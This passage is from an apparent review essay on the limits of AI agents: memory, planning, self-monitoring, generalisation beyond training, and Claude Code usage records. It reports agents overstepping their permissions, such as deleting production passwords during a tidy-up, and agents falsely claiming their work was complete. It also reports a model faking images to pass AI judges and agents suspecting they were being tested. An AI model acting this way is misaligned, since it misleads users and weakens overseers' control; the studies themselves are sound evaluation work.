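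Since current agents reason before they act, this narrow form of self-conditioning probably no longer limits them much. The experiment is also far simpler than real work, and an ordinary agent would write a short program to do the sum. An agent that misreads the cause of a bug has a different problem, because its later steps may all be sound but still rest on that mistake. Reasoning doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Continual Learning Bench*, for example, some agents held on to early wrong beliefs.

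For models that didn't reason, asking them to check their answers didn't fully solve self-conditioning, but removing the earlier history reduced it. This is another reason to build scaffolds that start fresh sessions, besides saving space in the context window.

### Making a plan and changing it

Experiments on planning itself are harder to interpret, because it is rarely clear whether a task failed because of the plan or its execution. To address this, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, lengthened tasks in a controlled way, either by adding necessary steps or by joining several tasks into one. They tested agents that used websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot.

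As Wang and colleagues added sub-tasks, success held up or fell slowly at first and then collapsed. Web agents collapsed after very few additions, while database and operating-system agents lasted longer. A sudden collapse suggests that the failure rate rises with task length, the opposite of Hamilton's result. The two results can be reconciled because Wang and colleagues lengthened tasks of one kind, whereas METR's longer tasks are different tasks. Uneven difficulty across METR's tasks can hide a rising failure rate. Wang and colleagues' scale also doesn't count steps evenly, because one added sub-task can require several more actions.

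Wang and colleagues then used a model to label the causes of more than 3,100 failures. The model attributed 72.5% to problems that arose during the work, including bad plans, misread instructions and earlier errors carried forward. It attributed the rest to limited memory, constraints the agent stopped following, and false assumptions. One agent deleted a backup before it had finished moving the data, so it could not recover when the move failed. Another applied a filter for new products but, many pages later, put a refurbished one in the basket, although the instruction was still in its context.

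The labels agreed well with a human expert's on a sample of 40 failures. Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems. Their evidence is weak, because the success curves cover only GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and METR's time horizons have grown several-fold since those models.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined plans separately from their execution. Its 4,209 cases include some with irrelevant or broken tools and some that can't be solved. The 12 models tested were weak at long plans, were easily misled by irrelevant or faulty tools, and had trouble recognising when to refuse a task. Trouble with refusing matters most for unsupervised work, where an agent may spend days pursuing an impossible goal.

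A bad first plan does less damage if the agent can revise it. *GAVEL* (2026) measured this with two small models that had to plan long sequences of actions. The 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 21.8% of tasks with its first plan and on 55.4% when it was told what had gone wrong and could plan again. For the 8-billion-parameter model, success rose from 41.2% to 76.4%, but it still failed on almost a quarter of tasks.

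In another version, ordinary software kept a map of the environment and corrected any step that broke the rules for an action, without calling the model again. This raised the smaller model's success rate to 67.7% and reduced calls to the model from 3.4 per task to one. The scaffold can therefore remove some planning failures, at least where the environment's rules are known. An AI research project has few such rules, since its purpose is to find out what works.

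*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested planning under uncertainty by having 12 models each run a simulated startup for one simulated year, over hundreds of turns. Each model had to manage staff, choose contracts and meet a growing payroll, while some clients were dishonest and results arrived late. Only three models consistently finished with more than the $200,000 they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million. GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million and cost one eleventh as much to run. Taking on too much at once was a common cause of failure.

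This is a direct sign of weak planning, because each decision was simple and the difficulty lay in how the decisions combined. The result dates from April 2026 and is based on three runs per model. The best models succeeded, so some agents could already handle a year of simulated decisions at that time.

The Salesforce project is a rare record of replanning in real research. Nijkamp and colleagues had their agent write down a hypothesis, success criteria and a rule for stopping early before each of about 40 experiments. The test environment for the final comparison still went through four redesigns. In one case, the separate reviewer noticed that a stopping rule would have compared a method with its rival during a temporary dip, which could have wrongly ended the experiment. The project succeeded because its procedures made the agent reconsider an original plan that wasn't good enough. This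 fits the Anthropic engineer's finding that Opus 4.6 still benefited from a separate planner.

### Tidy tasks and automatic scores

The main objection to time horizons is that METR's tasks are unusually tidy. They are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored by a program. Lee points out that real work often depends on other people, its goals can change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. These complications are more common in months-long projects, so the gap between measured and useful ability could widen as horizons grow. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that measured capability is growing faster than agents' ability to complete long tasks reliably in practice.

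METR accepts much of this. It describes its tasks as cleaner than real work, and reports that agents did worse on its messier tasks and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. In METR's note on the method's limits, one of the original paper's main authors adds that any task a program can grade can also be used for training. Models may therefore be especially well prepared for this kind of test.

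METR argues that the rate of growth matters more than any single horizon. If untidiness cut every agent's horizon to a tenth, the doubling time would be unchanged and each milestone would arrive 3.3 doublings later, which is about a year at the pace reported in November or two years at the original doubling time of seven months. METR has also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons there are very different in length. METR's argument fails if the penalty from untidiness grows as tasks get longer, and its original tasks were too short to rule that out.

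The November task set begins to address the problem. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and that models did worse on work that required judgement.

How much the objection matters for AI research depends on the job. METR chose its original tasks to indicate how well agents could assist with such research. The tasks closely resemble speeding up a training run when a fixed test measures the result, but not deciding which model to train next.

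## Self-monitoring: noticing errors and knowing when to stop

When no fixed test measures the result, somebody has to notice when the work goes wrong, and under close supervision this is usually the user. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes an agent that was repairing a database and reported that the missing tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and saw the same errors. The agent only then discovered that its new code discarded every command it should have run. Without the user, it would have based its next steps on tables that didn't exist.

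Agents often build on their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues examined failures on three agent benchmarks by hand and estimated that earlier errors had led to further ones in roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. They caution that it is hard to judge objectively whether a single step in these tasks is correct.

In the compounding-error model, suppose an agent errs on a share *e* of its steps and repairs a share *c* of its errors before they do harm. Its chance of finishing a 100-step task is then:

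(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))^100

| Share of errors repaired | Success with errors on 1% of steps | Success with errors on 5% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 61% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

Checking can also hurt, because the agent may "repair" a step that was right. If the agent in the 90% row, which makes errors on 1% of steps, also spoils 0.5% of its correct steps, its chance of success falls from 90% to 55%. If it spoils 1% of them, the chance falls to 33%, which is worse than if it never checked.

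Self-monitoring combines several abilities that researchers can test separately: judging the chance of success, finding a mistake, repairing it, reporting failure truthfully, staying within the task's limits and asking for help at the right moment.

### Reliability apart from average success

An average success rate doesn't show most of these abilities. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) measures reliability separately from success rate, with 12 metrics in four groups. The groups are consistency (getting the same result each time), robustness (coping with faulty tools and reworded instructions), predictability (whether the agent's confidence indicates if it will succeed) and safety (how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm it does).

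An agent's consistency score on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is its success rate on that task. Suppose two agents both succeed 60% of the time. One always completes the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four, so it scores 1. The other has a 60% chance of completing each task, so it scores 0.04. An employer could give the consistent agent only the work it can do, but would have to check everything the inconsistent one produced.

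The group tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on web research and customer service, with five runs per task. Calibration and safety improved noticeably over those two years, but consistency barely did. Agents usually coped with faulty tools, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to do a task. The results cover only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each.

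Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents need to be more reliable as they gain autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may still be a good assistant to someone who reviews its work, but it should not work unsupervised.

### Judging the chance of success

An agent's confidence is calibrated if it matches the agent's success rate, so that the agent completes 80% of the tasks it gives an 80% chance of success. Calibration alone isn't enough for an agent to know when to stop. An agent that succeeds on 35% of tasks and gives every task a 35% chance is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't distinguish the tasks it will fail from the ones it will complete.

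*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested both properties on 100 hard programming tasks. After each task, a fresh copy of the same model read the solution, without running the tests, and estimated the chance that it was right. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of its solutions worked. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

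Estimates during the work were little better. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell more in attempts that succeeded (46 points) than in attempts that failed (38 points). An agent that gave up whenever its confidence dropped would also have abandoned attempts that were going to succeed.

Overconfidence also leads to bad decisions about which work to accept. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The models had an even chance of being able to complete each one, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn $4.50. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high.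 After some failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 declined more contracts and earned more, but they hardly improved at telling which tasks they could do.

Training can reduce overconfidence. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent at every step for stating a probability close to the eventual outcome. In a simulated household, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its success rate did not fall. The agent could predict from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was worse at distinguishing failing from successful attempts at the same task, which an agent must do to decide when to change course.

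### Finding and repairing mistakes

In 2023, models were poor at correcting their own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023), GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to school mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds. When the experimenters used the answer key to stop it from changing correct answers, its accuracy rose to 97.5% instead. GPT-4 could fix some of its mistakes but couldn't tell which answers contained them. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reviews other research that similarly found models could fix an error once they knew where it was, but couldn't find it themselves.

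Part of the problem is that models are worse at correcting mistakes in their own output than in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical mistakes in one or the other. On average, 14 models that answered without first reasoning were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the mistake appeared to be their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of this gap. Tsui attributes the gap to training examples that rarely include corrections, whereas the data used to train reasoning models includes many.

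This explains only some natural errors. When Tsui presented mistakes that models had made as a user's, the models caught just 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to recognise the rest.

By 2026, models could sometimes correct their own errors, so the general claim that they can't no longer held. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models recheck their answers to logic problems, hard reasoning questions and word games without outside help. Pooled across models, results improved on every benchmark. The largest gains came on SAT problems, which ask for true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. These values are hard to find but easy to check. Rechecking removed about 66% of errors on average and spoiled at most 2.1% of answers.

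The gains were less reliable where checking was harder. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong.

Some of the improvement may come from the extra computing. Huang and colleagues had found that a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%, while a debate that used the same number of answers scored 83.0%. Stav and colleagues didn't compare self-correction with such a vote.

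A better model won't necessarily correct a larger share of its errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger model did, possibly because the stronger model's remaining errors were deeper. In the table's terms, *c* could fall as *e* falls.

### Reporting failure truthfully

An agent may know that its work is incomplete and still not report it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files that fit within their context windows. They counted a file as covered if at least one line unique to it reached the agent. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file. The agent falsely claimed that the review was complete in 52.8% of those incomplete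 reviews, and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%.

The false claims hid omissions, and the agents that made these claims missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file. The agents' own records already contained evidence that their work was incomplete, so they could have reported it accurately without any new skill in finding errors.

The problem also occurs in ordinary sessions. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real coding work and found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of cases where an agent had admitted the problem, most of the claims overstated success. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with each case.

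Estimates of how often agents overclaim depend on the judge. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real scientific requests, at least one of three model judges found overclaiming in 54.4% of runs, but all three found it in only 12.9%.

### Staying within limits and asking for help

An agent can complete its task and still do things its user never authorised. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 harmless tasks with opportunities to overstep. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains rubbish and the only copy of some production passwords. Several agents deleted the passwords along with the rubbish.

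Across about 7,500 runs, three products with permissive settings overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%, but asking works only if someone is available to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products, so the scaffold mattered a great deal.

Agents are also poor at recognising when they need to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, hid three to five essential details in each of 300 programming and database tasks and let agents question a simulated person. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had full information, but 39.3% when it had to work out what to ask. On the programming tasks, its result fell from 69.1% to 9.4%, which was still the best score among the four models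 tested. The scoring is harsh because missing one detail fails the whole task. Training a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions improved its results, and the skill carried over between programming and databases.

Timing also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld part of an instruction until a chosen point in the work. The table shows the share of tool-use tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts.

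| When the missing information arrived | Unclear goal | Unspecified data source |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

By the halfway point, answering an agent's question about the goal barely helped, because the agent had already built the wrong thing. In 300 sessions where agents could ask freely, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through on average, and Claude's came 50% of the way through.

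### Replacing self-checks with outside checks

Much of an agent's self-monitoring matters less if something else can check its work. A test can run after every change, and a proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if each step follows from the previous ones. Such a check removes the self-monitoring bottleneck if it covers the whole goal and the agent can't tamper with it. In the imagined week of work, a timer can show whether training got faster.

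Otherwise, the hard part becomes writing the check. Someone has to think of testing whether the faster code still uses all the data. A proof checker can't detect that a correctly proved theorem is the wrong one. An agent that deleted the passwords during a tidy-up task could still pass every test, unless someone had written one for that. Published checks also contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service benchmark because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

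Developers often use a second model to review work that no program can score. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes running the review in a fresh session, so that the model treats the work as someone else's and avoids the blind spot Tsui described. But the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment were fresh copies and were still far too confident.

Telling the models to look for bugs cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude and from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, but more than doubled the cost. Claude's estimates fell more for bad solutions than for good ones, although the sample is so small that this could be chance. GPT's estimates fell about equally for both, so it became more pessimistic without getting better at finding failures.

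Using a model from another company didn't solve the problem either, since every pairing of reviewer and author was overconfident. When the three models predicted success before the work began, they agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Agreement between reviewers is therefore weak evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes.

A reviewer does much better with the right instructions and records. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the full record of an agent's work and asked it to find false claims in the agent's report. It scored about 80% on a measure that gives equal weight to truthful and untruthful reports. It scored 93% when it also had a guide to the kinds of false claim the researchers had identified by studying hundreds of failures in earlier sessions.

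### What the tests can miss

Tests of self-monitoring need a known answer, so they are least informative about work where nobody knows the answer, including much research. Yang and colleagues had to leave 56 of 395 disputed claims unclassified because the records didn't show what had happened.

A test can also give away the behavior it is meant to measure. When Qu and colleagues listed the permitted actions in the prompt, Claude Code never overstepped, but it overstepped in 17.1% of otherwise identical tasks without the list. Listing the limits is useful in practice, but a test that lists them measures whether an agent can follow limits, not whether it can infer them.

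Models may also behave more carefully if they suspect a test. To make this less likely, Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut real coding sessions partway through and had another model play the user from there. When a model judge compared each type of session with other real sessions, it picked the continuations as more realistic 42% of the time, the original sessions 43%, and tests built from scratch 29%. In the continuations, how far the agents overstepped depended more on the situation than on the model.

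The agents hinted that they suspected a test in 5 of 900 continuations and in 1 of 100 real sessions. These counts include only suspicions the agents expressed, so an agent may have recognised the test without mentioning it.

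## Generalisation to unfamiliar and loosely specified work

Most tests of memory, planning and self-monitoring use software or office tasks with an exact definition of success. Many jobs are unlike anything in a model's training, and people who assign work often leave some requirements unstated. If agents do well only on the kinds of task their developers trained them for, better memory and planning won't make them much more useful elsewhere.

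### What automatic scoring rewards

Developers now train agents largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose an agent writes two fixes for a bug and both pass the tests, but one reuses a function the project already has and the other adds 200 lines of duplicate code. Both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the tidier fix.

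METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggests that agents may do better on work that a program can score than on work it can't. Agents could lag in whole fields where programs can score little of the output. Even in software, where agents are strong, they could neglect the parts of a job that no program scores.

The opposing view is that broad enough training closes these gaps by itself. An agent can't learn a separate trick for each of many thousands of tasks, so training should strengthen habits that help almost everywhere, such as exploring before acting and testing guesses. Some small experiments fit this view. Froger and colleagues improved a model's programming in long sessions by training it only on assistant tasks, and Trinh and colleagues found that skill at asking questions carried over between programming and databases. But these are all similar kinds of computer work, and architecture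 is much less like programming than they are like each other.

METR also suggests that language models might supply the missing rewards by grading work that no program can score. If that worked well, the gap would be less likely to last.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough

In software, people can review the same work that automated tests have scored. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand and found that none was good enough to merge into the project as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but METR estimated that these four still needed an average of 26 minutes of repairs, about a third of the time the original developers had taken for a whole task. In all four, the model had not written adequate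 tests of its own code, and three had poor documentation.

In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers (the people who decide what enters a project) reviewed 296 changes written by AI and 47 written by people, without knowing which were which. They approved only 68% of the human changes, all of which their projects had once accepted. METR adjusted for this strictness by counting an approval rate of 34%, for example, as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the agents' approval rates were about 24 percentage points lower than their automatic test scores, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

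METR doesn't consider this a fundamental limit. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems with style and project conventions, but they would help less with changes that broke other code or failed to solve the original problem.

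Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark that tests whether a maintainer would merge an agent's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). For the current version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each. A solution scores zero if it fails any essential criterion, and otherwise earns a weighted score for correctness and design.

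The tasks deliberately leave some requirements unstated. For example, the instructions may describe a bug in one part of the code when a related part has the same bug, and a thorough agent should fix both. Cognition contrasts this with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. That task's instructions list the features to leave out and require the new code to run at least 5,000 times as fast as the old.

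Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, when FrontierCode 2.0 came out in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% the next month, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These scores include partial credit, so they aren't the share of changes a maintainer would merge. They still show that inferring unstated requirements remains difficult even in software, where agents have had the most practice.

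### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests a much wider range of work. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Human evaluators compare the agent's version with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

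The table combines Anthropic's figure for November 2026 with earlier ones from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The project counts follow from the percentages.

| Best result | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
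| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The number of projects that agents completed rose from 6 to 99 in about 13 months. In late 2025, it was reasonable to think that agents could write software but couldn't do most other commercial work, but such a rapid rise is very hard to reconcile with a fixed barrier between the two. The best model still fails 141 of the projects, though, and Anthropic reports scores of only about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

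The scaffold changed along with the models. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the new one, which the Center for AI Safety used in July. A second agent played a demanding client, opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent faulty work back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The budget for each project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. Some of the July gain therefore probably came from better checking and a larger budget, which makes it weaker evidence of better generalisation.

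The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with AI judges. The judges' scores were nearly 3 times too high for GPT-5.5 and about 2.5 times too high for Claude Opus 4.8. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fakes only by opening the 3D model.

If a judge accepts three times as many projects as it should, at least two thirds of the accepted projects are failures. Training on these judgments would reward failed work that looks successful, so the judges of July 2026 were not ready to supply the missing rewards for this kind of work. An AI critic is safer inside the scaffold, where it can send work back for improvement while people still decide what passes.

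Freelance projects also suit an outsider better than most jobs do, because the client has to put the necessary information into the brief. METR's time horizons have a similar limit, because the people it timed didn't know the project. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Some failures on loosely specified work may therefore reflect missing background knowledge, which better memory could supply.

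### Games with unknown rules

The Remote Labor Index covers varied work, but developers can easily find more floor plans and animations to train on. ARC-AGI-3 tests performance on unfamiliar tasks more directly, because an agent has to discover even the goal of each game.

Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In one common failure, a model understood the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood how the whole game worked. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly in the scaffold that preserved its reasoning.

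Astra also needed less experience than people to learn the games. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions taken by those who completed each level. With the scaffold that preserved its reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games.

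In a separate test where Astra could run code, it wrote new tools for each game. For a maze game, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened.

This is strong evidence against the claim that current models can handle only what they saw in training. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and an agent can test a guess immediately by making a move. Developers have also had public examples of the format. Success in these games is therefore much weaker evidence about work with slow or vague feedback, such as designing for a client who may take a week to reply and may not explain why they dislike a design.

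### Rates of progress outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks. In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling.

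Self-driving was improving much more slowly. METR estimated that the time horizon of Tesla's driving software doubled only 0.6 times a year. At that rate, it would grow 2.3-fold in two years, while one that doubled every four months would grow 64-fold. AI performance in a weak field can therefore improve exponentially and still fall further behind performance in other fields.

These figures are rough. A critic in Transformer, a publication about AI, objects that many of the human completion times are guesses and that the tasks are as unrealistic as METR's own. METR had only one benchmark for image-based computer use, and its creators attributed 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks, which have little to do with generalisation. The benchmarks also provide almost no evidence about management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

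Time horizons don't suit every kind of work either. METR found that models answered questions about longer videos almost as well as questions about shorter ones. On the Remote Labor Index, the time a person needed for a task didn't predict whether an agent would fail at it. Success there depends more on the kind of work than on its length, so the index's rising scores can't be converted into a time horizon.

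Whether a field is hard for AI models depends on more than how easily a program can score the work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best overall result, but they describe it as bad at software engineering, a field with plenty of automatic tests.

### Coverage or generalisation

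Once a benchmark is known, developers can train models on similar tasks, so a rising score may reflect familiarity with the tasks rather than a better ability to handle unfamiliar work. Small benchmarks are especially vulnerable to this. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks in METR's original set that take people one to four hours, the range in which the best models progressed during 2025. Practice on a few similar tasks could have changed the estimates considerably.

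Comparing a model's scores on an old benchmark and a newer, harder one gives some idea of how well its skills carry over. Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3, an existing model, more reinforcement learning on coding (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). SWE-2 came within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1, but scored 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The next table shows results on FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition released seven weeks later.

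| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |

The benefit of SWE-2's extra training carried over to FrontierCode 2.0. Its lead over Kimi K3, the model it started from, was 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one. The new version also has larger tasks and stricter criteria, so the leading models may have been much better all along, with the old version too easy to show it. Cognition made both SWE-2 and the benchmark, so its training may suit the new tasks unusually well.

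A developer could separate coverage from generalisation by training two copies of a model, one on every available kind of task and the other on everything except, say, architecture. If both did equally well on architectural projects, the skill would have come from training on other tasks. Outsiders can't run this comparison because they don't control which tasks leading models are trained on.

For much ordinary work, it matters little how an agent learned to do the job. An employer who needs floor plans has no reason to care whether the agent learned from thousands of them or from something else, and developers can keep collecting examples of any job that many people do. Training on many examples can also help a lot in AI engineering, where similar tasks recur and programs can score many of the results. It helps less with a research question that nobody has asked before, because there are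 no past examples to train on.

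## Agents in ordinary use: usage records and surveys

People who hand work to an agent decide how much to trust it based on experience, how serious a mistake would be and their employer's rules, and they rarely consult its benchmark scores. Usage records show how much autonomy they give agents as a result, and surveys and interviews help explain why they don't give more.

### How long agents work between human turns

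In Claude Code, a turn begins when Claude starts working on a message and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Only the longest turns became much longer. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

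Turns lengthened smoothly, even when new models came out. If ability alone had determined turn length, each release should have caused a jump, so Anthropic suspects that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. The argument isn't conclusive, because people need time to discover what a new model can do. When Anthropic's own staff used Claude, its ability and autonomy rose together. Between August and December, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

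Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts actions, such as reading a file or running a command, in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Running time is a more awkward measure because a faster model finishes sooner. Each user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than a hundred.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They had apparently stopped approving every step and started watching for problems. Some may just have changed a default setting they disliked, so a beginner's close supervision is poor evidence that the agent needs it.

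### Why agents stop and users interrupt

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by cause. The table lists the most common ones.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
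| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They changed the requirements | 5% |

Of Claude's stops, 23% are for access or approval, which a more capable model would still need, and 34% are requests for information. None of the five categories covers tasks that Claude finds too hard, but an agent can stop only for problems it notices. Users' interruptions reveal some of the problems it misses. The largest group of interruptions combines corrections with missing context, and better memory of the project might have supplied that context.

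Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted. This is more encouraging than the benchmarks in which agents failed to ask for essential details. But the records don't show whether Claude asked at the right moments, and Claude Code's Plan Mode may have prompted some of the questions.

### What the user contributes

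In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude took about 16 actions per message when it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user kept control of the details.

Claude took more actions per message and succeeded more often when the user knew the subject better. A message from a novice led to about five actions, and a message from an expert led to twelve. Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success means that Claude judged the session successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, and other users did so 5% to 7% of the time.

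The same agent can therefore work longer and more successfully when its user can describe the problem precisely and recognise a bad answer. Anthropic compared sessions with similar tasks, values and dates, so the gap probably isn't due only to experts choosing easier work. But Claude rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, and a session that goes well may make the user look more expert.

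Coding skill mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. An accountant who knows which rules a script must follow can direct the agent almost as well as a programmer. This fits the earlier evidence that agents struggle with unstated requirements, because experts leave fewer requirements unstated.

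### Success on longer tasks

The Anthropic Economic Index covers a wider range of work. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to estimate, for each task in a sample from November 2025, how long a person would have needed and whether the attempt succeeded. The success rate fell as tasks got longer, as it does in METR's tests, but much more slowly.

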